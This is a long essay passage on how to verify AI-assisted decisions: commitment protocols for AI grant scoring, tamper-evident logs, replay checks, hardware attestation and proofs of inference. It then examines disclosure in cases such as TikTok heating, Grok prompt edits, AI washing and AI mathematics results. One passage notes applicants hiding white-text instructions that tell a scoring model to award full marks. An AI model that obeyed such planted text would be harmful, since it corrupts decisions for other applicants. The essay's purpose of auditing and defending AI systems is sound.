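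Tipton first rigged a draw in Colorado in 2005. Beforehand, he set a test computer to the date and time of the draw, ran the program repeatedly and wrote the results on a legal pad. His brother then played all those combinations. In December 2010 Tipton himself bought a ticket that won $16.5 million, and colleagues later recognised his voice in a video from the shop. The ABA Journal reported that investigators recovered a number generator used in Wisconsin, repeated its draws and got the same winning numbers. Tipton confessed, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

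Accounts differ on how the extra code got past the outside inspectors. According to the New York Times, a testing laboratory approved it. According to an investigator's affidavit described by the ABA Journal, someone installed it after the audit. If the affidavit is right, comparing the hashes of the installed and audited programs would have exposed the change. If the laboratory approved the tampered program, the hashes would have matched, and a commitment would only have ensured that the tampered program was used. In both cases, a public seed drawn after ticket sales had closed would have helped, because anyone could have recomputed the winning numbers with an independently written program.

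### Ways around the protocol

An operator who commits separately to each of 600 permitted options, on different websites or under different names, and later reveals only the most convenient one has as much choice as if they had made no commitment. The remedy is to name one public register in the call document and count only the first entry for that call.

The operator can also refuse to open a commitment, or abandon a run after seeing an unwelcome list. If the operator can restart once with a new seed, a friend who had a 30% chance of winning now has a 51% chance. The funder should therefore leave a copy of the rules and r with an auditor in advance. It should define a failed run by a criterion that software can check without looking at the ranking, such as more than 20 missing scores, and restart with the same seed. It should also publish whatever the abandoned run produced. The protocol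 cannot stop a funder from cancelling the whole call, but if the abandoned list is public, applicants can see who would have won.

Choosing the moment of the draw is another way to choose the seed. If the rules promise "a value from the NIST beacon on 15 March", the operator has 1,440 values to pick from. An applicant who would win with only one seed in 1,000 has about a 76% chance of winning with at least one of those values. Specifying exactly which beacon value will be used removes this choice. An operator who contributes a secret value to the seed, and may withhold it after seeing the beacon value, can also choose between two results, much like an Ethereum participant who skips a turn. It is safer to leave the operator's values out of the seed.

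Private rehearsal is harder to prevent. An operator who has the applications before committing to a prompt can run every prompt on them many times. Because the public random seed is not yet known, the operator can't predict the exact winners or choose a prompt for a lucky result, but can still learn which prompt gives a friend the highest average score and commit to that one.

Committing before the call opens prevents rehearsal on the actual pool. Applicants can also use drand to encrypt their files until a certain time, because the signature for a future round can serve as the decryption key. But an operator who has read a friend's draft can still rehearse with it on last year's applications, and no method can rule that out. The funder can make such rehearsal less useful by having someone other than the operator list several acceptable configurations and letting the beacon pick one.

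Cryptography cannot fix a rule written to fit a known candidate. Suppose the prompt gives extra credit for "interdisciplinary work on coastal sensors", and the operator knows one person who does it. The commitment will prove only that the funder never changed this rule. The operator may also have chosen among many natural-looking procedures, as in the BADA55 demonstration. It helps to have people with no stake in the winners write the rule, give a reason for each part of it, and test it on earlier applications to see whom it favours.

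### Correcting mistakes under a fixed rule

A fixed rule also stops the operator from correcting obvious mistakes. Suppose the funder in the earlier example discovers only after the run that 40 files were missing their last pages. If it follows the rule, 40 people are disadvantaged by a software fault. If it repairs the files, it changes the pool after seeing the winners, which the protocol was supposed to prevent.

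The IETF decides in advance how to handle each kind of problem. Once the administrator has published the numbered list of volunteers, nobody may add or remove a name, because changing the list's length could change every selection. People whose eligibility is in doubt stay on the list. If the draw picks someone who turns out to be ineligible, the administrator skips that person and takes the next one, so each doubtful name affects at most one place. The administrator must refuse anyone who complains after the deadline about being left off. This is harsh on someone with a good case, but it stops the administrator from choosing which late complaints to accept.

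Skipping ineligible winners is riskier for a grant funder, because staff who check eligibility after scoring could move a friend up from 53rd place by disqualifying higher-ranked applicants. The funder should check every application before the run. If that costs too much, it can check the top 70 after the run, using staff who see the files in random order and do not know the ranking.

For faults that appear later, the funder can write an exception procedure into the rules it commits to. In the example with the missing pages, it might work like this:

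1. Anyone may report a fault, but a person who can't see the scores decides whether it is real.
2. The funder looks for the same fault in all 1,000 files and repairs every one that has it.
3. The software rescores the repaired files with their original seeds.
4. The funder publishes the reason, the number of files affected, and the list of winners before and after the repair.

The two lists show how much the exception mattered. If three names differ, it changed who received three grants, and readers can judge whether the reason for it justified the change. The second step limits discretion the most, because an operator who can repair or ignore each of the 40 files separately has 2⁴⁰ options, while one who has to repair all or none has two.

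The record of exceptions needs protection too. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, as the outputs of the NIST beacon do, so that deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. The funder also has to publish the latest hash regularly, or it could rewrite the whole record.

No list of exceptions will cover everything. A supplier might withdraw the committed model a week before the run, or a beacon might publish two conflicting values. Eastlake, writing after several such surprises at the IETF, concluded that once one happens, it is usually too late to name a new source without raising suspicion. The administrator can only make a reasonable choice and hope that people trust it. A funder can at least name an outsider in advance to make that choice, and require written reasons before the run.

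## Proving which system produced the output

A funder that has published a commitment still needs evidence to prove that it followed the committed rules. The evidence must link each announced score to the committed model, the committed prompt and the application as submitted. It can come from a log, someone who repeats the run, the chip that did the calculation, or a mathematical proof.

### Logs that reveal later edits

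The funder can link its records of runs in a *hash chain*, as it does for exceptions, by including in each record a hash of the one before. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording the decisions of AI agents, calculates each link roughly as

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the new record and H is a hash function. A later edit to one record changes every hash from that point on.

A chained log is weakest at its end. An operator who dislikes the last 50 runs can delete them, and the remaining records still form a valid chain. The logger in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, accepts a truncated log, even an empty one.

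A *transparency log* makes such deletions easier to catch. It stores the records in a Merkle tree, like the one that fixes the pool, and the log's keeper regularly publishes the top hash, called the root. The keeper can then prove that a given record is in the log, and that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Certificate Transparency uses this method to record the certificates that identify websites. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 KB.

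Someone other than the operator has to keep the roots, or the operator could show one log to the applicants and another to the auditor. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording individual AI decisions, allows an outside witness but does not itself detect conflicting logs, so the applicants and the auditor have to compare the roots they received. A cloud company's log helps only if that company is neutral. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's CloudTrail service protects logs from tampering but requires trust in Amazon, so it does not help in a dispute with Amazon.

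Logs take little effort to keep, but they can't show whether a record was true when the operator made it. If the system produces 78 and the operator types 92 before saving the record, the log will contain an intact record of 92.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

An auditor can catch the false 92 by running the model again with the same weights, prompt, application, settings and seed. This takes about as much computation as the original run, and the applicants then have to trust the auditor instead of the operator. However, the second output may not match the first even if the operator was honest.

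Running the same model twice on the same input can produce different answers, even at temperature zero. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how random the model's answers are, and at zero the software always picks the most probable next token (a word or fragment of one). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the answers still differ.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

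A language model adds up thousands of products at each step. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up those sums. This can change the results slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and since each token influences the next, the rest of the text can then differ too. An applicant's score can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.

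Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

After the company rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Over 50 trials, the ordinary version gave up to 18 different outputs for one test, while the deterministic version gave only one distinct output in each test.

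These fixes work when the hardware and software stay the same. A different type of chip or software version may still give a different answer, so the funder has to record both, and the auditor has to obtain the same ones. Recording the seed alone does little. *Break Step* (2026) replayed 24 outputs from two small models with the original seed and reproduced only three in full.

Short answers are less likely to diverge when a system is rerun. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model at temperature zero gave the same result on 385 of 388 test items after a restart, and on all 11,900 items in another experiment. At the first rate, replaying 1,000 applications would change about eight results. If one of the eight was near the cut-off, the change could easily decide a grant, so the auditor needs a way to distinguish rounding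 differences from tampering.

### Checking an answer that does not match exactly

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose measuring how far each recorded token is from the one the auditor's computer would have chosen. Many programs pick a token by giving each candidate i a total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is random noise from the seed. The token with the highest total wins. The auditor recalculates the totals with the same seed and finds the gap

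δ = (highest total) − (total of the recorded token)

Suppose that, for one application, the auditor gets a total of 12.31 for the answer "80" and 12.30 for "81". If the funder recorded 81, rounding could explain it. If the funder recorded 92, which has a total of 7.4, rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

To check a longer answer, the auditor gives the model the full recorded text, calculates the gap at every position, and compares the average gap with a threshold set from honest runs. An early mismatch does not affect later positions, because the model predicts each one from the recorded text before it. Processing a finished text this way is often three to five times faster than generating it.

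In tests on three models, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest runs from runs with a 4-bit version of the model, which stores each weight in less memory. It scored above 0.999 at a false-alarm rate of up to 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one model and a mix of chip types, the standard average could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

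These results are mostly about a supplier who cheats every customer to save money, whereas a funder's operator may want to change only one score. A single false score of 92 would hardly affect an average over thousands of tokens, so the funder's auditor should also check the largest individual gaps, especially among the winners. But testing each application separately with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten of 1,000 honest results. And if the model is almost equally likely to output 80 or 81, an operator could rerun it until it gave the preferred score, and no replay would expose this.

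Checking the model's internal values takes far fewer tokens than checking its words. Karvonen and colleagues detected the 4-bit version after only two tokens with a second method, which compares compressed internal values. But an operator could write any answer, feed it to the right model and record genuine internal values for it, so this check shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

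*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model's internal values by sampling. The supplier commits to all the values, and the auditor starts at a random point in the output and works back to the input, checking one calculation per layer. This takes the supplier milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. However, the formal guarantee covers only cases where the supplier used a substantially different model, and each check reveals some of the model's data.

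### When the model has changed or gone

Replay requires the original model. If the funder rented the model and the supplier has since withdrawn it, an applicant who appeals six months after the decision can't get a replay. A funder that expects appeals can choose a model whose weights are public, or have the supplier deposit a copy with the auditor.

A hosted model can also change while keeping the same name. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that kept Anthropic's service from selecting the most probable tokens and went undetected for weeks. They also cite an evaluation of companies hosting the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools.

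A funder can check for such changes by giving the model the same test questions before and after the run. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) adapts McNemar's test for this purpose and detects accuracy drops as small as 0.3%. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two results differ. Suppose that, out of 10,000 questions, the model got 60 right only before the run and 30 right only after it. Accuracy has fallen by just 0.3 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time if nothing had changed. The test can show that the model got worse, but not which applicants lost a grant as a result.

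### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some chips can produce evidence during the run that can still be checked after the model is gone. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is an *attestation*. On recent systems, the main processor and the NVIDIA graphics chip each provide one, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

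Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies this to research funding. Each application goes through five steps:

1. The funder hashes the submitted file, converts it to plain text and hashes the text.
2. The protected area loads the model, the prompt and the scoring criteria, and the processor signs a hash of them together with a fresh number that prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.
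3. The software checks the text against its hash, runs the model, and hashes the full input and the answer.
4. It signs all the hashes, the answer and a time stamp with a key that exists only inside the protected area for that session.
5. The funder stores this signed bundle in a transparency log.

An auditor can then compare the hashes with a list of approved software that the funder published beforehand. A different model or prompt would give a different hash, and changing a score after the run would invalidate the signature.

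The conversion to plain text happens outside the protected area, so if a fault dropped the last page, the bundle would still be valid. The auditor has to repeat the conversion to find such a fault. Bicakci's conversion step also checks for hidden instructions, such as white text in which an applicant tells the model to give full marks, and records any it finds. Bicakci acknowledges, however, that no list of such tricks can be complete.

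Applicants have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the chip's built-in software and the service that checks the signatures. They also have to trust whoever approves the list of software. If the funder approves the list, it has a conflict of interest, and Bicakci would prefer an independent body.

Measurements of the performance overhead differ widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protected H100 chips processed 4–8% less text per second. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an overhead of 35–63% on a newer H200, with different software. Even the higher overhead would be manageable for 1,000 applications.

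### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The checker can pick a random list of numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and if C is wrong, the test fails for almost every r.

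Proof systems for language models use more complex tests of this kind to cover every step from prompt to answer. The prover first commits to the weights and intermediate values, then derives the random numbers from hashes of those commitments, so it can't choose numbers that would let a false proof pass. A zero-knowledge version also keeps the weights secret.

Proving which system produced an output was impractically slow until recently. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. As late as April 2026, Bicakci called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models large enough to evaluate grants. By November, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reported that published systems took about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, though their models and hardware differ too much for a close comparison.

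Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model for which this has been done so far. In the same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system that handles longer texts with smaller models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32 billion parameters |
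| Speed on one graphics chip | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 16,384 in 398 seconds |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What it checks | By default, one token, which must be the model's top choice | Every token, the random sampling and where the answer stops |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

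Sable would suit the funder better, because any substantial application would exceed 1,024 tokens. Solberg estimates that proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At the same price per second, proving one score for each of 1,000 applications of 16,384 tokens would cost about $275 and take one chip 4.6 days. Averaging ten scores per application could multiply both figures by ten.

The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so the funder has to run that version, which is a little less accurate. For the main model Solberg tested, the whole-number and ordinary versions had the same top choice of token 86.3% of the time. The whole-number version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary version. Using the whole-number version isn't dishonest if the funder commits to it, but some winners near the cut-off would probably change.

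*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves a random sample of the calculation so that the supplier can keep running the ordinary model. At the default settings, a supplier could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch suppliers who save money with a cheaper model, and says explicitly that the system does not protect against small changes to the output. An operator who changes 78 to 92 would be making a small change of this kind.

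### Runs that nobody announced

Any of these methods could support the funder's claim about the run it announced. The table shows what an operator could still do under each one.

| Method | Whom applicants have to trust | Cost for 1,000 applications | What the operator could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log with an outside witness | The witness | Very low | Enter a false score in the first place |
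| Replay | The auditor | About one more run | Choose between nearly tied scores |
| Attestation | The chip manufacturer and whoever approves the software | A run that is 4–63% slower | Alter a file before it reaches the chip, if nobody repeats the conversion |
| Full proof with Sable | The cryptography and the checking program | About $275 | Alter a file before the run |

In every row, the operator could also rerun the system and announce only the preferred run, which would still have a valid attestation or proof. Bicakci's bundle contains hashes, a time stamp and the answer, but no run number. The log is outside the protected area, so an operator could leave the other runs' bundles out of it.

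Sable takes its seed from a value the client supplies, which stops a supplier from trying out seeds on a client. But a funder that runs its own model is both client and supplier, so it still needs a beacon value named in advance.

A proof also cannot show that the pool was complete or the inputs were true. If the operator removed three strong applications, the proofs for the remaining 997 would all still be valid. A correct calculation on a false CV gives a false score, as with the false household answers in Colombia. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing zero-knowledge systems cover only the model's calculation for a single answer.

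Hidden runs are much harder if every request has to pass through one gateway that keeps count. It could work like this:

1. Applicants encrypt their files so that only the gateway's attested software can open them.
2. For each request, the gateway assigns the next run number and records the hashes of the application and the configuration, the seed and the time.
3. It sends this record to a log held by an outside party and waits for a signed receipt.
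4. Only then does it run the model and release the score. If the run fails, it records the error under the same number.
5. When scoring ends, the outside party publishes the last run number and the final root.

The order of the third and fourth steps matters most. If the gateway released the score first, an operator could see it and shut the system down before the record was safely stored. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies the similar problem of issuing AI decision receipts that survive a crash, but its log is local and it offers no public witness.

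Consecutive numbers make missing records obvious. If the rules call for ten scores for each of 1,000 applications, the last number should be 10,000. If it is 10,040, the funder has to explain 40 extra runs, and the hashes show which applications they involved. If an operator restored an old copy of the gateway to reset its counter, the outside log would already hold a record with the next number.

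The gateway also has to be the only way to read the applications, which requires the encryption in the first step. Otherwise an operator could paste them into another copy of the model. Encryption would not stop an operator from rehearsing with a friend's draft. But like the European bank's archive of loan trials, the gateway would save every attempt made through it without relying on anyone to report it.

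### Auditors with confidential access

Publishing everything would make checking easy, but it would expose unpublished research ideas and let applicants tailor their next proposals to the model. The log can avoid most of these problems by storing hashes in place of sensitive values, as *Mandato* does. The funder can reveal a particular value later without filling the log with personal data. As with a commitment, each hash needs a random value mixed in.

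Zero-knowledge proofs go further and can show the public that one committed model and prompt scored everyone, without revealing either. Sable does not offer this secrecy yet, because its proofs reveal parts of the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct a secret model. If the funder proved the scores of several applications together, anyone checking the batch could also learn what was in the applications.

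A zero-knowledge proof would also hide a prompt written to suit a known candidate, so someone outside the funder has to read the prompt.

An independent auditor, bound by a duty of confidentiality, can check which system produced the output. The auditor receives the model, the prompt, the applications and the full log, then replays a random sample of cases and every case near the cut-off. The public report can then give the number of runs, mismatches and unexplained records without quoting any proposal. An applicant who appeals can receive the record and score for their own file.

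The funder could try to deceive the auditor by handing over a fairer model than the one it used, which Anchuri and colleagues call *fairwashing*. To prevent this, the auditor should hash the model and prompt they receive and compare the hashes with those in the public commitment and in each attestation. Without an attestation or proof, the replayed scores have to match the announced ones closely enough to rule out a different model.

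Auditing also requires the funder to keep the applications for a while, which conflicts with deleting personal data promptly. The funder can set a fixed period for appeals, then delete the applications and the random values. After that, an auditor could still count the runs and check their order, but could no longer reproduce anyone's score.

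## Public claims that an AI chose or worked alone

Most claims that an AI chose something or worked alone reach the public without an audit. They appear in product descriptions, investor pitches and company blog posts. Outsiders usually learn what the people involved did only later, from leaked documents, court filings or the company's own notes.

### TikTok's heating button

TikTok described its main screen, the For You feed, as a stream of videos chosen by an algorithm that predicts what each user will like. In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed that staff could also push videos they chose into users' feeds, a practice they called "heating". The article drew on internal documents and accounts from six current and former employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance.

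According to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*, staff entered the number of views they wanted a video to get, and the system made sure it got them. This goes further than moving a grant application up a ranking, because the operator sets the result and the software only determines who will watch.

Employees often used heating to court influencers and brands. Forbes reported that some also heated their own accounts or those of people they knew, and that one such account gained more than three million views. Heated videos carried no label, so users could not tell them from ordinary recommendations.

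An internal TikTok document quoted by Complex said heated videos got about 1–2% of all daily views, which it called "a large portion". *The Secret "Heating" Button* (Fernandez, 2023) reports TikTok's reply that staff heated only 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds. Both figures can be right if the document counted views and TikTok counted separate videos. In that case, the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video overall.

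The share of views is the better measure of influence. People have limited time to watch, so most views that staff gave to one video were taken from others. At a share of 1–2%, someone who watched 200 videos a day would see two to four heated ones.

A TikTok spokesperson said the purpose of heating was to give users more varied content. That is a reasonable aim for an editor, but it doesn't explain why TikTok left the videos unlabelled. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a first step".

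### Trending Topics and Grok

Facebook had a similar dispute over Trending Topics, a short list of news subjects it showed users from 2014 to 2018. Facebook stated on its help pages that the list was based on what people were discussing, the user's location and the pages the user had liked. In May 2016 Gizmodo reported that contractors edited the list, and a former contractor accused colleagues of keeping out conservative stories. The Guardian then published internal guidelines that let the team "inject" topics the software had missed and "blacklist" ones it had picked.

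Facebook told the US Senate that it had found no evidence of systematic political bias and that the team had approved liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates. It could not exclude isolated improper actions. Equal rates are decent evidence against a broad political slant, but they are little help in judging any one story. They also do not support the impression that software alone made the list.

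In August 2016 Facebook dismissed the contractors and gave the software a larger role. Within days, the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. The contractors' editing had evidently been useful, and Facebook could have described it openly from the start.

A chatbot's operator can change every answer at once by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each user's question. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval.

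In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

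Both changes came to light because users noticed something odd. An instruction that only made Grok's answers slightly more favorable to one politician might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the prompt makes such an edit easier to spot, but users still need one of the technical methods already described to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Human work sold as AI

Unlike the legal tests of human involvement discussed earlier, which are about whether a person contributed enough to a decision, fraud and consumer-protection cases concern whether a company told the truth about what its technology did.

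Nate was an American shopping app that offered to buy things for customers on any website. Its founder, Albert Saniger, marketed it as working "like magic" through AI, according to Leiva (2025), a lawyer who reviewed the case. On 9 April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York announced securities and wire fraud charges against Saniger. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, filed a parallel civil complaint.

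The authorities allege that false statements about AI helped the app Nate raise about $42 million, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025). The indictment put the app's true automation rate at "effectively zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. Morris (2025) reported in Fortune that prosecutors say workers in the Philippines and Romania handled the orders. These are accusations, and the charges do not prove them.

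Several other cases settled, so no court tested the regulators' account of the facts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, brought one of them.

| Company | What it said | What the regulator said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It used AI and its clients' data to choose investments | SEC: it did not have the abilities it described | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
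| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | SEC: the claim was false | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, which supplied restaurants | Its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | SEC: the vast majority of orders needed human help | Order to stop violating the law, no fine, January 2025 |
| DoNotPay, an online legal service | It was "the world's first robot lawyer" | FTC: it had not tested whether its work matched a human lawyer's | $193,000 payment, final order February 2025 |

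Presto's case is the most similar to Nate's because both concern people doing work that the company credited to software. The other three companies allegedly exaggerated what their software was or could do.

A claim about automation can also mislead even when its numbers are accurate. Suppose software completes nine of the ten steps in every purchase, and a person always does the tenth. The company can truthfully say it has automated 90% of the steps, but the share of purchases it completes without a person is zero. An investor who wants to know whether the business can grow without hiring more staff needs the second figure.

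### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

AI laboratories have generally disclosed more than these companies did, and their AI usually did produce the work. People influence the outcome mainly by choosing the problems, the runs and the results to publish.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) announced in *The AI Scientist-v2* the first paper written entirely by AI to pass peer review. Their system, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities, proposes ideas, writes and runs code, and drafts a manuscript. They submitted three papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference, where reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance. The researchers then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

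Nobody edited the code, results or text. But people made choices at several stages:

| Stage | What remained | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | About 40 ideas, in two batches | The system, with people changing its instructions between batches to get more applied ideas |
| Picking ideas | 3 ideas | People |
| Running experiments and writing | Several complete manuscripts for each idea, one per random seed | The system |
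| Picking manuscripts | 3 manuscripts, the best for each idea | People |
| Peer review | 1 paper above the bar | The workshop's reviewers |

One success in three submissions is therefore not the system's success rate, because each extra run gave the system another chance to produce an acceptable paper that a good judge could pick out. Yamada and colleagues don't give the number of runs. They say they wanted to see whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, "and not what fraction of the time it can do so".

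They compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They also argue that they could have avoided the last choice by sending every manuscript to peer review, which they did not want to do. These arguments have some merit, because by the earlier measure, picking one manuscript out of eight adds only three bits of choice, far too few to write a paper.

However, supplying those few bits required judgement that the system had not shown. In their own assessment, the researchers picked out the same paper as the reviewers, so they were apparently good at telling a strong manuscript from a weak one. A laboratory that ran the system without such people would still have to find the good manuscript among those it produced.

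Passing peer review is also weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. Reviewers gave the accepted paper an average score of 6.33 out of 10, and the type of venue that accepted it typically takes 60–80% of submissions. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the paper's code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, which can make a model look better than it is. They also found a figure caption that described the results incorrectly.

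### Ten problems set by outsiders

In mathematics, a laboratory can choose which open problems to try and announce only those it solves. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 removed that choice. Mathematicians set ten research problems whose answers they had found but never published, so an AI could not look them up.

OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. It judged at least five probably correct, after first counting a sixth that turned out to be wrong (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Readers can therefore see the failures as well as the successes, and know that the company did not pick the problems.

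OpenAI also disclosed its part in the work, which it called "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. For some problems they asked it to expand or clarify a proof after hearing from experts, and for some they chose the best of a few attempts. The company described the exercise as a sprint, less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

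The Stack reported that the challenge's rules did not allow people to help the models, and that OpenAI's researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. The researchers later developed a method that they said would give similar results without human help, but they had tested it on only one proof. Their successes are good evidence that the model could prove research-level theorems with some guidance, but much weaker evidence of how many of the ten problems it would have solved alone.

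Google DeepMind entered the same challenge with its research agent Aletheia. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reports that the agent solved six problems according to most of the experts consulted, though the experts disagreed about one of the six. Google DeepMind also released the raw prompts and outputs, so readers can check what people typed instead of relying on a summary written afterwards.

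### Mathematical results of late 2026

Later in 2026, laboratories moved from set challenges to famous open problems they chose themselves. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. An unreleased model found the arguments and prepared the manuscripts with people. It then wrote versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI also released the model's own account of how it found each solution, but not the number of problems it had tried.

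Willison (2026) noticed the omission at once. theHigherGeometer (2026) later repeated a rumour on Mastodon that the company had attempted about 500 problems. If so, the success rate was about 2%, but nobody has confirmed the number of attempts.

*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that Anthropic's result that August began when an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied Claude's proof of the new bound and wrote a shorter version for experts.

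The new bound is valid even though nobody asked for it. But a model working on a hard problem can produce many by-products, and people decide which to announce. Anthropic's account is useful because it includes the original task and the model's failure at it.

### The Navier–Stokes race

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's unusually detailed account of how the work started.

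On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had resolved two of these problems. They set agents to work on all the unsolved problems and a few others. The agents had a solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

OpenAI also reported the work on the other problems. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens in total, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison estimated that the total would cost $15 million at the public price of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. At that price, Navier–Stokes, the solved problem, accounts for about $6.5 million, so reporting only that figure would leave out more than half of the estimated cost.

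The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on related problems, relying heavily on AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. The agents may well have found the proof without human help after launch. But people had learned from the rumour which problems might be worth several million dollars of computing, and readers would not have known that from the proof or the transcript.

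### The October release

By 21 September, OpenAI's newest internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company had not yet published the results. AGMAI, the independent group named in the title, asked mathematicians how laboratories should release such results and received over 600 replies.

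AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September. The group objects to laboratories testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use at all. It recommends that laboratories that do so anyway publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of each result. It also wants them to explain how each problem was chosen and report how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

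On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 sets of related results, and said it had drawn on this advice. The table compares some of the recommendations with the release as described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
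| Time and cost for each result | Estimates of computing used, with an average equal to about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro |
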